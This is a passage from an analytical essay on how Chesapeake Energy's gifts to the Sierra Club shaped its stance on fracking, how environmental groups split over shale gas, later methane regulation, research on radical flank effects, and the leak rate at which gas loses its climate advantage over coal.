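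The policy let chapters oppose fracking only one project at a time and barred them from calling for a statewide ban, according to Baer (2012) in *Council of Delegates advances Chapter's position on fracking*. The industry wanted to drill 80,000 wells in New York. No group of volunteers could fight that many permits individually, so the policy came close to banning effective opposition by the Atlantic Chapter.

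Six days before the vote, *Shale Gas Activism* (2009), an unsigned briefing on the anti-drilling movement, noted that the national office was working directly with Chesapeake and with McClendon's American Clean Skies Foundation, and that a hard line on fracking would endanger both relationships. It did not mention the gifts, so an outsider could see the conflict of interest without knowing about its largest part. The briefing also described pressure from the other side, because many of the members who elected the board opposed fracking. A policy of strict conditions without bans is roughly what one would expect from leaders trying to satisfy both sides.

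It is less clear that the people who drafted the policy felt the first pressure. Brune credited the policy to a task force led by volunteers. If those volunteers knew as little about the gifts as the ones on the Beyond Coal team did, Chesapeake could have influenced them only through staff or officers who knew more.

### Other groups that called gas a bridge

Other environmental groups also saw gas as a bridge fuel. NRDC's *Finding the Balance* (2008) has a chapter called "Natural Gas Is a Bridge, Not a Solution", and EDF took a similar position. If groups without gas money reached the same conclusion, the Club probably didn't need the money to reach it.

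This argument depends on the other groups having had no gas money, which is hard to establish. Dow Jones reported their views but not their funding. TIME named neither as a recipient, but quoted Chesapeake's spokesman as saying the company had supported "a number of organizations". Until February 2012, anyone making this comparison would have counted the Sierra Club among the groups without gas money. The groups' opinions also weren't fully independent of one another. Burger mentions a conference in Aspen, Colorado, which Pope attended, where leaders of several large environmental organisations and gas executives worked out how to present shale gas to the public.

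NRDC is a more useful comparison for how a group that accepted gas behaved towards drilling. By late 2009, according to *Shale Gas Activism*, NRDC belonged to a New York City coalition called Kill the Drill, spoke at its rally and backed a federal bill to regulate fracking. It still saw more gas as something to bargain with in its effort to win a national cap on carbon emissions. So a national group could accept the bridge argument and still campaign against drilling in New York, in the same months when the Sierra Club's national office was asking its New York chapter to keep quiet. Some of the difference may be because NRDC has its headquarters in New York City and has no chapters to manage. But belief in gas as a bridge does not by itself explain the Club's reticence.

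### Gas policy after the gifts

The Sierra Club's position on gas didn't weaken when Chesapeake's payments stopped, at least not soon. One would expect it to have weakened if Chesapeake had been paying for it. In her September 2010 memo on the end of the gifts, Mann still called gas necessary. In November, Brune said that gas had "a relatively lighter footprint than coal or oil".

The chapters were not ready to oppose fracking either. Delegates from all 63 chapters meet once a year to advise the board, and in September 2010 they voted down a resolution from the Atlantic Chapter that the Club should oppose fracking completely. Baer, the chapter's delegate, thought the others did not yet know enough about fracking. Whatever their reason, they had no donor to please. Over the next year the Club encouraged members to hold screenings of *Gasland*, a documentary about people living near gas wells.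 In September 2011 the delegates voted 34 to 20 that chapters should be free to seek bans in their own territory. The board referred the resolution to a committee, so the restriction on chapters outlasted the money by more than a year.

Burger remembers an earlier change. He writes that Brune met delegates from New York and Pennsylvania within two days of starting work in March 2010, and that soon afterwards the Club stopped calling gas "clean" and removed every mention of a "bridge" from its energy policy. This is hard to reconcile with Mann's memo or with the policy itself. The list of board amendments at the end of the Sierra Club's *Energy Resources Policy* shows none between May 2009 and 25 July 2011. The July 2011 version does drop the idea of a bridge. It sets a goal "to develop and use as little natural gas as possible" and prefers replacing coal plants with renewables. An earlier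 Sierra Club draft from the same year was more favorable to gas. It listed several advantages of gas over coal and had a section headed "Bioenergy, Gas, Oil and the Transition". The adopted text cuts the list to half a sentence and drops "the Transition" from the heading.

Burger probably remembered the 2011 amendment as earlier than it was. Or he may have been thinking of how the leaders talked, since Brune's June memo and the parts of Mann's September memo that TIME quotes refer to a "transition" rather than a "bridge". The Club gave up the bridge argument either while Chesapeake was still a donor, if Burger is right, or eleven months after turning the money down, if the amendment dates are right. Either way, the change of view did not coincide with the end of the gifts, so the discrepancy makes little difference to the question of influence.

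This is evidence against the idea that the money bought the Club's position, but it is weaker than it might seem. Leaders who have defended a position for three years don't usually abandon it in a month, whatever their reasons for adopting it. The gifts also ended because the leaders wanted to be free to push the gas industry harder. Brune told TIME that the Club needed "to be unrestrained in our advocacy", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the money hadn't restrained it.

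The Club later turned fully against gas. When it launched Beyond Natural Gas in May 2012, Mann, who had called gas necessary twenty months before, called its growing share of the country's energy "particularly frightening" because it delayed investment in clean energy. RedState's *Seriously, Sierra Club?* (2012), a hostile commentary, quotes her alongside a *Wall Street Journal* editorial, which argued that the Club had changed its mind because gas had become cheap enough to threaten wind and solar as well as coal. Its price had fallen from $8 or more per million British thermal units in 2008 to $2.50. The *Journal* meant this as a criticism, but that threat would have been a good reason to reconsider the bridge argument.

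By January 2016 the board had adopted a policy against all fracking and had begun opposing new gas-fired power plants, including those that run only at times of peak demand. The Sierra Club (2016) explained that building them would divert money from clean energy. Its *Fracking for Natural Gas and Oil* guidance now calls chapters "the best judge" of strategy, as the Atlantic Chapter had wanted in 2009.

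The price of gas, the evidence about drilling, the Club's executive director and its donors all changed between 2007 and 2012, so the history of a single organisation can't show how much each change mattered.

### Corporate gifts and regulatory comments

A study of many organisations can give better evidence than a single case. American federal agencies must publish most proposed rules and consider public comments before finalising them. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) matched nearly a million comments that organisations had filed between 2003 and 2016 with tax records of grants from large companies' charitable foundations, to test whether nonprofits became more likely to comment on the same rules as a company after taking its money.

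Bertrand and colleagues compared each pair of company and nonprofit with itself in other years, to avoid mistaking shared interests for an effect of the money. A drug company, for example, tends to fund health charities, and both tend to comment on health rules. In the year of a grant and the year after it, the two were 76 percent more likely to comment on the same rule. The absolute increase was small, about 0.13 percentage points, because a given pair did this in only 0.175 percent of years on average. The timing is more informative than the size of the increase, because in the strictest version of the test, grants that came after the comments had no such association with them.

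After a grant, the text of the nonprofit's comment resembled the company's more than was usual for that pair, but the effect was small (about 6 percent of a standard deviation) and only borderline significant. A separate measure of how negative the comments were showed no systematic change. The effect on regulators was clearer. When a recent grantee had commented on a rule, the agency's published discussion of the rule was closer to the donor company's own comment by 16 percent of a standard deviation. Agencies that regularly cite commenters by name were also more than twice as likely to mention the company in these cases.

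Bertrand and colleagues offer two interpretations, which the data don't fully separate. Nonprofits may change what they write in return for money (purchase), or companies may give to nonprofits that already agree with them just when a rule comes up (funder selection). Funder selection is somewhat less plausible as the whole explanation, because companies would have to time their gifts very precisely. But it can also do harm, because a regulator who doesn't know about a grant will take the nonprofit's comment as independent support for the company. Congressmen who heard Pope praise gas in 2009 were in the same position, even if he believed what he said.

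The study makes it more plausible that a donor influenced the Club, but it doesn't cover gifts like Chesapeake's. It leaves out direct company donations and large personal gifts by executives because nobody can trace them reliably. Bertrand and colleagues suspect that companies use those channels for the influence they most want to hide, so the effect there may be larger. The study is also poorly suited to detecting whether donations kept groups silent, since it counts only the comments they filed.

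One of their case studies looks much more like a bought position than anything known about the Club. An association of children's dentists had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, but after taking $1 million from the Coca-Cola Foundation, it described the evidence as "unclear".

### How strong the case is for each effect

The case that the money bought the Club's position is weak. The Club preferred gas to coal before it had the money and after it gave the money up. Its acceptance of new shale gas and Pope's warm promotion of it are more suspicious, but both have other explanations. Pope told Dow Jones in December 2009 that he was sure the fifth of the membership living near drilling would be unhappy. He added that many people who complained about drilling were using fuel from elsewhere, often produced with more harm to the environment. He seems to have weighed the two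 harms and made up his mind.

Funder selection almost certainly happened. McClendon chose a campaign that was already attacking his competitors and helped pay for it to go national, while the people fighting gas wells were mostly chapter volunteers with far less money. That must have given the Club's coal campaigners, who found gas useful in their fight against coal, more influence inside the organisation, although nobody has measured how much. Donors can also select by withdrawing money. Bertrand and colleagues cite the St. Louis branch of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, which lost its regular grant from Peabody Coal after it criticised coal to regulators. The company explained, "We only give money to our friends." Selection is hard to notice from inside because every recipient can be sincere, which is also why it matters for AI safety groups that take developers' money.

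The instruction to the Atlantic Chapter and the contrast with NRDC suggest that the money kept the Club quiet, but they don't prove it. The Club also had an ordinary reason to want its chapters to follow national policy, and it was already wary of blanket opposition in 2006, when the draft policy required a documented finding of undue harm before anyone opposed a specific facility. And Brune's June 2010 memo listed fouled wells in Wyoming, polluted rivers in the Northeast and dirty air in Texas while Chesapeake was still a donor. Still, it seems more likely than not that the relationship made Pope's national office slower to look into fracking in 2008 and 2009. The office's internal correspondence from those years might settle the question.

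The Club certainly lost trust, and that loss did not depend on any of the other three. Adams, who campaigns for nuclear power, cited Brune's favorable comments about gas in November 2010 and wrote that Brune would find it hard to prove the donations had not influenced them, although the Club had turned the money down by then. He also suggested that gas money might partly explain the Club's opposition to nuclear power, although that opposition began decades before the gifts. Burger wondered whether the complicity of national environmental groups had something to do with President Obama's praise of gas drilling. These suspicions range from doubtful to plainly wrong, but the Club had hidden the gifts for years, so people had little reason to take its word.

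## Why did environmental groups split over gas, and what did the split change?

Money doesn't fully explain the split over gas. Some groups with no known gas money called gas a bridge fuel, and many opponents of drilling agreed that coal was worse. The two camps also shared some policy goals. In September 2009, according to *Shale Gas Activism*, 160 organisations signed a letter backing a bill to regulate fracking under the federal drinking-water law, from which Congress had exempted it in 2005. Earthworks, which helped local groups oppose particular wells, organised the letter, and NRDC, which accepted gas as a bridge, signed it. The signatories disagreed about whether drilling should go ahead in the meantime and whether environmentalists should help companies drill better.

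### What each side weighed

In December 2009, Carl Pope remarked to Dow Jones about the unhappy fifth of Sierra Club members living near drilling. His remark seems to imply that the other four-fifths, and the climate, stood to gain from closing coal plants. This is reasonable as a headcount, but it leaves out how much each person gains or loses. A member with a gas well at the end of the road might lose her drinking water, while a member in Chicago would get a very small share of the benefit of a slightly cooler world. Pope's fifth also left out most people who live near gas wells, because they don't belong to the Sierra Club.

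A national group could also bargain, as NRDC hoped to do with gas and a carbon cap, but a small group founded only to protect one watershed had nothing to trade.

People who agreed about the harms could still disagree about whether regulation would work. Supporters of gas thought strict rules could make drilling safe enough. Opponents had just watched Congress exempt fracking from one of the main laws that might have governed it, and they doubted that regulators would enforce new rules against a powerful industry. A ban is easier to enforce, because an inspector only has to check whether there is a drilling rig. Mark Brownstein, who led EDF's work on gas, accepted much of the opponents' argument. He told Kirkland (2012), in *'Big Green' groups walk a tightrope between anti-frackers, regulators*, that there was "every reason for the public to be skeptical" about whether anyone would write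 and enforce stronger rules.

Groups that liked gas but disliked fracking also had trouble separating the two. Utilities and politicians would not commit to gas without confidence in a steady supply at a stable price, and by 2009 that supply had to come from shale. Anyone who wanted gas to replace coal on a large scale therefore had to accept fracking, at least tacitly.

The groups also disagreed about whether to meet with gas companies. Fred Krupp, EDF's president, served on a federal advisory panel on shale gas, which called for more oversight but concluded that states could regulate drilling adequately with guidance from Washington. Opponents thought his presence made a weak conclusion look as if environmentalists supported it. Josh Fox, who made *Gasland*, called EDF "a rogue organization". Michael Brune was more careful. In his previous job he had negotiated a deal that got the retailer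 Home Depot to stop buying wood from old-growth forests, so he could hardly object to talking to companies. But he told Kirkland that if he announced on Facebook that he was meeting eight gas executives, people would want to know why. After the Chesapeake gifts, the Club's members no longer assumed that such a meeting was innocent.

By the autumn of 2012, the Sierra Club and NRDC had moved closer to the groups that opposed drilling. Both were endorsing rallies for bans, and NRDC had started a project to give legal advice to drilling opponents in five states.

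### EDF's case for working with drillers

That left EDF as the most prominent negotiator. In a blog post addressed to people who wanted it to support a ban, the Environmental Defense Fund gave three reasons for seeking regulation instead:

1. Fracking was already normal practice. More than 90 percent of new onshore oil and gas development in the United States used it, and shale's share of gas production had risen from 16 percent in 2009 to more than 30 percent.
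2. Gas was pushing out old coal plants, which EDF welcomed, but power was only part of the market. About two-thirds of American gas went to heating, chemicals, fertiliser and other uses, so even a complete switch to clean electricity would leave a great deal of drilling.
3. Companies were producing gas in ways that did unacceptable harm to air, water, land and communities.

The point about heating and chemicals is a good reply to anyone who thought that building wind farms would end fracking. The point about normal practice is weaker than it seems. Nobody could have stopped fracking nationwide soon, but states with few or no shale wells, such as New York, could still refuse it. If the harm was already unacceptable, one might expect EDF to favour a pause until the rules were in place. EDF seems to have thought that it could not win a pause in most states, and that it would lose its influence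 over the rules by campaigning for one.

In August 2012 Michael Bloomberg gave EDF $6 million for this work. He announced the gift in a newspaper article he wrote with George Mitchell, the Texas oilman who had led the industry's adoption of horizontal drilling and fracking. Bloomberg was already funding Beyond Coal, so three months after the Sierra Club launched Beyond Natural Gas, its largest publicly known donor was also funding the rival approach to gas.

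EDF used its access to the companies partly to get data. It recruited nine of them, including Shell, for a study of how much methane leaked from their operations, because very little was known about the leaks and the companies controlled the sites. Opponents thought the study's purpose was to expand drilling.

### The Center for Sustainable Shale Development

In March 2013, after two years of talks, four gas companies (Chevron, CONSOL Energy, EQT and Shell), five environmental groups, including EDF, and two foundations launched the Center for Sustainable Shale Development in Pittsburgh. The centre published 15 standards for drilling in Pennsylvania, West Virginia and Ohio, covering areas such as waste water, fracking fluids, exhaust from drilling engines and the flaring of gas. A company could pay about $30,000 for outside auditors to check whether it met the standards, and received a certificate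 if it did. The centre's board had twelve seats, four each for environmentalists, companies and independent figures.

The standards applied only to companies that volunteered, but the four founding companies had about eight million acres between them, so their compliance alone would have been valuable.

The Sierra Club attacked the centre the next day. Deb Nardone, one of its campaign directors, compared the plan to putting a Band-Aid on "a gaping wound" and said that most natural gas had to stay in the ground. Brownstein replied that EDF wanted the standards in addition to strong regulation, according to Begos in *Sierra Club blasts new plan to improve fracking*. Companies were already fracking in these states, he argued, so it made sense to improve how they did it. The Club's own policy had rested on best practices little more than three years earlier.

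In May, after Krupp had joined the centre's board, opponents sent him an open letter. Common Dreams counted more than 70 signatories, both groups and activists, including Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth, Josh Fox and the actor Mark Ruffalo. Pacific Standard's *The Environmental Defense Fund Is Pissing Off Fellow Environmentalists* counted 68 groups, and the individuals probably account for the difference. The signatories wrote that the companies wanted to extract as much gas as they could at low cost, while environmentalists wanted as little extracted as possible. They asked the press and the public to understand that "neither EDF nor CSSD represents the environmental and public health communities".

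That request was probably the part that could hurt the companies most. They could have adopted 15 standards on their own, but far fewer people would have believed in those standards without EDF's name on them.

Brownstein wrote on EDF's blog that the standards needed to go further. Pacific Standard, which still preferred some rules to none, pointed out that they did not cover abandoned wells, for example. In his reply, Brownstein conceded much of what the critics said about the standards, but he did not address their complaint about who speaks for environmentalists.

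Galbraith and Connor investigated the partnership's funding in *The Big Green Fracking Machine*. They wrote as critics, for the Public Accountability Initiative, a research group that disclosed its own funders. They found that the Heinz Endowments, a Pittsburgh foundation, had paid all five environmental groups to take part, including $50,000 for EDF. The foundation's president sat on the board of the pipeline company Kinder Morgan and owned more than $1.2 million of its stock. Neither the foundation nor the centre mentioned this on its website. The Pennsylvania Environmental Council held one of the environmental seats. Nine of its 18 directors worked for members of the gas industry's regional lobby group, including a senior director at Chesapeake.

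This is damaging for the council, whose seat was environmental mostly in name, but less so for EDF. Galbraith and Connor list trustees and large donors with gas investments, but rich people invest in many things. They name no gas company that paid EDF, but they could not rule it out because EDF did not disclose its donors. Heinz does not look like a tool of the industry either, since close to half of its $11.5 million in gas-related grants between 2009 and 2012 went to groups critical of fracking.

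They also report a more direct harm from EDF's closeness to the industry. An EDF gas specialist had reviewed two university studies favourable to fracking before they were published. In late 2012 the University of Texas withdrew one of them after an independent panel criticised its scholarship and undisclosed conflicts of interest, and the University at Buffalo closed the institute that had produced the other.

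### What the industry knew about the split

Gas companies followed these divisions closely. Stratfor, a private intelligence firm in Austin, Texas, wrote *Shale Gas Activism*, the memo of 15 December 2009 that described the Sierra Club's conflict of interest. WikiLeaks later published the firm's files. According to Type Investigations, a non-profit newsroom, Stratfor prepared the memo for ExxonMobil. Type Investigations places Exxon's purchase of the shale producer XTO several months after the memo, but Dow Jones reported the purchase in December 2009, so Exxon was getting this analysis at about the time it committed some $40 billion to shale. The merger agreement let Exxon back out if Congress made fracking illegal or "commercially impracticable".

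In the memo, Stratfor's analysts described the split and the Sierra Club's awkward position in detail, but they did not advise Exxon to exploit either. The memo therefore doesn't support Type Investigations' report that Stratfor underlined the potential for driving a wedge between moderates and radicals.

Better evidence of such advice comes from 2010, when Stratfor gave a Canadian tar sands company a presentation that sorted environmental groups into radicals, idealists, realists and opportunists, and described how the company might defeat their campaigns. In a second article, Type Investigations reported that the American Petroleum Institute, the largest oil and gas lobby in the US, was paying Stratfor more than $13,000 a month for intelligence on activists. Stephen Kretzmann, whose group Oil Change International was among those profiled, thought the institute wanted to know "who they can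 deal with and co-opt and who they can't". Galbraith and Connor found that a gas industry publicist drew a similar distinction at a Houston conference in 2011, where he put EDF among the "solutions-oriented" groups.

Stratfor's advice may not have changed much. A Greenpeace investigator said that nearly everything the firm told its clients about groups like his was wrong, and neither article traces a gift or a partnership to its advice. Chesapeake had been paying the Sierra Club for more than two years when Stratfor wrote its memo, and the Club's chapters had fallen out with the national office without the firm's involvement.

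### New York's ban

The opponents had their greatest success in New York. The state's environmental review, which had held up permits since 2008, gave them time to organise. A campaign in New York City focused on the upstate watershed that supplied 90 percent of the city's drinking water, which gave millions of people a local reason to care. Kirkland reports that 39 communities had banned fracking and nearly 100 more had passed moratoriums by the autumn of 2012. The state's highest court upheld local bans in June 2014.

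That December the state health commissioner, Howard Zucker, concluded that the health risks of fracking were too uncertain for it to go ahead, and Governor Andrew Cuomo's administration announced that it would ban the practice. The ban became official in 2015, and the legislature wrote it into law in 2020. Zucker had not found proof of serious harm, but he thought the industry should have to show that fracking was safe. The Atlantic Chapter had taken a similar position in 2009, when the national office wanted it to keep quiet. The national office's support for gas did not prevent the ban, and it is hard to tell whether that support delayed it.

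New York was an unusually good place for opponents to win. Companies had leased a lot of land but had drilled hardly any shale wells, so few people yet depended on the income. By 2014 gas was cheap, and companies had plenty of other places to drill. In Pennsylvania, where the drilling boom was well under way, opponents won nothing comparable statewide.

The ban kept fracking away from New Yorkers' water and land. It probably did much less for the climate, because New Yorkers went on burning gas from other states. To that extent, Pope's complaint about opponents who used fuel from elsewhere was fair. But the ban achieved its supporters' main goal, which was to protect the places where they lived.

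### Methane rules in Colorado and Washington

EDF's clearest success came in Colorado in February 2014, when the state became the first to regulate methane from oil and gas production directly. EDF had worked out the proposal with three large producers, Anadarko, Encana and Noble Energy. Companies had to check their sites for leaks regularly, as often as monthly at the largest ones, and repair any they found.

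The negotiators may have had help from people who wanted no deal at all. In November 2013, shortly before the governor proposed the rules, voters in several Colorado cities passed bans or moratoriums on fracking. Companies facing more such votes had good reason to show the public that they were being regulated. A year earlier, Brownstein had told Kirkland that people who called for a ban were "helping to drive the regulatory changes that are necessary". But in 2016 the state's supreme court struck down Longmont's ban and Fort Collins's moratorium.

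Federal methane rules have been much less stable. The Obama administration adopted the first limits for new oil and gas sites in 2016. The Trump administration removed them in 2020, and Congress restored them the next year. In March 2024 the Biden administration strengthened the rules, extended them to existing wells, and required each state to write a plan for those wells. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that the 2024 rule would keep 58 million tons of methane out of the air (Santarsiero, 2026, *President Trump Unveils EPA’s New Contradictory Methane Proposal at Campaign Rally*).

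Trump has rolled back or blocked methane limits in both his terms (Baddour, *After a Decade of Efforts to Regulate Methane*, 2026). His administration delayed the 2024 rule, and the timeline in EPA's *2026 Actions to Reduce Burden on the Oil and Natural Gas Industry* (2026) shows a first set of changes in April 2026. On 27 October, Trump told a rally in Lubbock, Texas, that he was "officially terminating" the rules. Legally, the termination was only a proposal, open for public comment until at least mid-December.

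According to EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the proposal would save $45 billion and increase production by 210 million barrels of oil and 1.4 trillion cubic feet of gas. Oil drillers could again burn off the gas that comes up with the oil, which the 2024 rule would have made them sell. EPA would also end a programme in which certified outside monitors report very large leaks.

The most important change may be the one for "marginal" wells, which produce very little. Under one of two options, EPA would write separate standards for them. EPA puts their number at 783,000, or 79 percent of all American oil and gas wells. They yield only 6 percent of the country's oil and gas but release roughly half of the industry's methane, according to studies cited by Cuadros (2026) in *EPA to Loosen Methane Rules, Boosting Pollution From Oil and Gas Wells*. Lenient standards for these wells could therefore undo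 much of the 2024 rule to preserve a small amount of fuel. EPA argues that the rule would have forced many of them to close, including wells that families own on their own land, and that some states already have workable rules.

A fuller repeal may follow. In February 2026 EPA withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger health, the legal basis for its climate rules. Santarsiero reports that EPA still maintains it can regulate methane from oil and gas, but has left open whether it will change that position.

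The Sierra Club and the Environmental Defense Fund, once opponents over gas, now both oppose EPA's plan to roll back federal methane rules. When EPA's head, Lee Zeldin, announced the plan to oil and gas companies in New Mexico, the Sierra Club's Rio Grande chapter led a protest outside, according to the club's *EPA Preparing to Roll Back Methane Pollution Safeguards* (2026). In its *Statement* (2026), the Environmental Defense Fund accused EPA of putting polluters first.

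Regulations can outlast bans. Colorado has kept and tightened its methane rules, while courts struck down its local bans. New York's ban and Colorado's rules have both lasted because the state governments continued to support them. EDF's national strategy needed the same lasting support from a federal government that changed hands in 2017, 2021 and 2025. This is a serious problem for the bridge argument, which depended on effective regulation. Seventeen years after Podesta and Wirth proposed requiring producers to capture their methane, most existing wells still had no federal methane limit in force.

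### The radical flank effect

Brownstein's remark about people who called for a ban describes what sociologists call a radical flank effect, the effect of a movement's radicals on the standing of its moderates. Radicals may discredit moderates by association, or they may strengthen the moderates' bargaining position (Vox, 2017).

A much-cited study of the effect concerns Bill McKibben, a writer who organised rallies against fracking with Josh Fox in 2012. He also led a campaign to get universities and other institutions to sell their shares in fossil fuel companies. Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman used text-analysis software on about 42,000 articles, published in 300 newspapers between 2011 and 2015, to map who and what dominated the climate debate. As the campaign spread, marginal ideas such as a carbon tax moved towards the centre, according to the University of Michigan's *A seemingly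 symbolic action shifted the climate change debate*. In a summary that Resilience republished, Schifeling and Hoffman concluded that McKibben had affected the terms of the debate more than the companies' finances.

It is hard to know how much of this McKibben caused, because much else happened in climate politics in those years. Newspaper coverage also does not necessarily lead to policy, and Congress did not pass a carbon tax.

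Experiments can isolate the effect better. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and one about climate. In the climate experiment, everyone first read about a group named Climate Action Today. Its aims were either moderate (phasing out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years) or radical (ending all use of fossil fuels within a year). Its tactics also varied, from peaceful marches to damaging company property and throwing stones at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a moderate group, Global Warming Warning, and rated the group.

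Support for the moderate group averaged 73.2 points out of 100 among people who had read about radical tactics, and 69.3 among the rest. The difference was small, about a seventh of a standard deviation, but statistically significant, and the animal rights experiment had a similar result. Radical aims made no significant difference to support for the moderate group in either experiment. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public judges a group more by its tactics than by its aims. They acknowledge that reading about two groups in quick succession may exaggerate the contrast between them.

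Environmentalists split over gas mainly because their aims differed, so the result about aims is the one that applies. New York's opponents of fracking mostly used the same tactics as moderates, such as holding rallies, lobbying and speaking at public hearings. On this evidence, their demand for a ban would not by itself have made the national groups more popular. The demand could still have helped EDF negotiate with companies and regulators, which is what Brownstein had in mind, but the experiments measured only public opinion.

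Some evidence also comes from a real campaign. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for a week. Social Change Lab, a research organisation, surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after, and Markus Ostarek and colleagues published the results in 2024. The share who supported Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had increased tended to become more favourable to Friends of the Earth. However, the survey had no control group, and a United Nations climate conference was taking place at the same time. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was not associated with greater support for climate policies. The relationship was slightly negative, though this may have been chance.

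Newer experiments offer less evidence that radicals help moderates. In the largest, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, which used a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens, learning about extreme protests did not help a more moderate group and reduced support for climate policies. Nylund and colleagues tested 178 Australian students and 511 people in the UK, and found that extreme tactics hurt the group that used them but not the wider movement, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *the backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025). *They're going too far*, an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, found that moderates did better with the public when they distanced themselves from the radicals. Testori (2026) points out in *Do Words Matter* that earlier research described protests in neutral terms, whereas people usually hear about them from sources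 that take a side.

The studies suggest that radical tactics sometimes make moderates a little more popular, but none of them tested a moderate group that takes money from the industry it wants to moderate. The nearest evidence is an old study by Herbert Haines, who coined the term "radical flank effect". He tracked the income of seven major civil rights organisations from 1952 to 1970 (Waging Nonviolence, 2022). According to Social Change Lab, he found that the rise of more radical black organisations led white donors to give more to moderate ones such as the NAACP.

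If companies react as those donors did, a campaign to ban drilling would make them more eager to fund moderate environmental groups. The moderates would have more money, but the companies might be paying precisely to avoid what the radicals wanted. Chesapeake's gifts don't fit this pattern well, because they began in 2007, before there was much organised opposition to shale gas, and were aimed at coal. The companies that joined the Pittsburgh centre in 2013 fit it better. The effect could also be spoiled if the public knew about the money. The moderate groups in the experiments gained because they looked reasonable next to the radicals, and people who knew that gas companies were paying a group might attribute its reasonableness to the payments.

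Moderates can also make other groups look more radical. Beth Little of the West Virginia chapter complained to Dow Jones in 2009 that the national office's support for gas "makes us look like the extremists that the industry wants to call us anyway". Her chapter was only more sceptical about drilling than the national office. A gas company might value this effect more than any direct help from the moderate group, since it could answer local objections by pointing out that the Sierra Club itself favoured gas.

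## Was gas better for the climate than coal?

Most people on both sides of these disputes assumed that gas did less harm to the climate than coal, but the Sierra Club's Atlantic Chapter doubted it in 2009. Its doubts were fair, because the answer depends on how much methane leaks, and hardly anyone had measured that. The comparison is simplest for a single unit of electricity, which leaves aside whether a given gas plant actually replaces coal.

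### The break-even leak rate

Suppose a gas plant burns *m* kilograms of methane to make one megawatt-hour of electricity, which lasts a typical American household about five weeks. If a share *L* of all the gas produced leaks on the way, only 1 − *L* of it reaches the plant. The wells therefore have to produce *m*/(1 − *L*), and *m* × *L*/(1 − *L*) escapes. Multiplying the escaped methane by its global warming potential (GWP), the warming from a tonne of it compared with a tonne of carbon dioxide, gives:

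gas footprint = carbon dioxide from burning + GWP × *m* × *L*/(1 − *L*)

The break-even leak rate is the value of *L* at which this equals the footprint of the coal plant.

A gas plant that turns 50 percent of its heat into electricity burns about 144 kilograms of methane per megawatt-hour and emits about 396 kilograms of carbon dioxide. A coal plant that is 35 percent efficient emits about 970 kilograms for the same amount of electricity. Alvarez (2012) used similar figures in *Climate implications of natural gas operations*.

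The coal plant thus emits 574 kilograms more carbon dioxide, and gas loses its advantage if leaked methane causes as much warming as that difference. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) now gives methane from fossil fuels a GWP of 82.5 over 20 years and 29.8 over 100. Over 20 years, 7 kilograms of methane warm the planet as much as 574 kilograms of carbon dioxide. If 7 kilograms leak and 144 reach the plant, the wells have produced 151, so the break-even leak rate is about 4.6 percent. Over 100 years, the same warming takes about 19 kilograms of methane, so the break-even rate is about 12 percent.

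More detailed studies get similar results. For Germany's power plants, *On the climate benefit of a coal-to-gas shift* puts the median break-even leak rate at 4.9 percent over 20 years and 9.8 percent over 100. Farquharson (2017) compared new, advanced plants in the United States and found that gas with a 4 percent leak rate was about as bad for the climate as coal over 20 years. Over 100 years, gas was still better than coal at a 5 percent leak rate.

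### Coal mines, old plants and sulphur

The calculation above leaves out the methane that coal mines release. *A commentary on "The greenhouse-gas footprint of natural gas in shale formations"* (Cathles, Brown and colleagues, 2011) assumed that each tonne of coal releases 8.4 cubic metres of methane if it comes from a deep mine and 2.3 if it comes from a surface mine. If a tonne of coal holds about 24 gigajoules of heat, counting this methane raises the 20-year break-even for gas to about 6 percent against deep-mined coal and 5 percent against surface-mined coal.

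The age of the coal plant matters about as much. An old plant that is 30 percent efficient emits roughly 1,130 kilograms of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, which puts the 20-year break-even at 5.9 percent (again leaving out the mines). A new plant that is 40 percent efficient emits about 850 kilograms, which lowers the break-even to 3.7 percent. *Benchmarking natural gas and coal-fired electricity generation in the United States* gives break-even rates from 4.4 to 20.9 percent for 337 existing coal plants, depending on the time horizon, the plant's efficiency and the emissions from mining and transporting its coal.

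In 2007 the Sierra Club was fighting proposals for new coal plants, so the lower figure applies to its first campaign. Gas had a larger advantage over the old plants that the Club began trying to close around 2010.

Sulphur, however, delays the climate benefit of switching from coal to gas. Burning coal releases sulphur dioxide, which forms particles that reflect sunlight and cool the planet. These particles fall out of the air within weeks of a plant's closing, while the benefit of emitting less carbon dioxide builds up over decades. Tom Wigley, a climate scientist at the National Center for Atmospheric Research, included this effect in a global model of the switch. According to a summary by Energy Innovation, a climate policy think tank, the switch began to reduce warming only in 2050 if no gas leaked, and as late as 2140 if 10 percent did. Even without leaks, it avoided less than 0.15°C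 of warming by 2100.

The lost cooling is real, but it is a poor reason to keep burning coal. The particles that cause the cooling also kill people, and regulators were already making power companies remove the sulphur. Wigley's result is more useful as a warning that replacing one fossil fuel with another could slow warming a little but not stop it.

### Twenty years or a hundred?

Methane warms the planet intensely for a short time. About 63 percent of a release is gone after 12 years and 98 percent after 48, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's 2012 Q&A about its research, *Greater focus needed on methane leakage from natural gas infrastructure*. Much of the carbon dioxide from a power plant stays in the air for centuries, so methane counts for less when the two gases are compared over a longer period.

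Robert Howarth, an ecologist at Cornell University, and his colleagues Santoro and Ingraffea argued for the shorter, 20-year period in *Methane and the greenhouse-gas footprint of natural gas from shale formations* (2011). They called it critical because the world needs to reduce warming in the coming decades. Faster warming also leaves people and ecosystems less time to adapt, and may trigger irreversible changes such as the loss of ice sheets.

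Lawrence Cathles, a Cornell geologist, and his colleagues preferred to measure the warming from each gas over 100 years. They quoted the physicist Raymond Pierrehumbert, who compared carbon dioxide to mercury in a fish because both accumulate. If a country runs gas plants at a steady rate, the amount of leaked methane in the air levels off after a few decades, whereas the extra carbon dioxide from running coal plants instead would keep building up.

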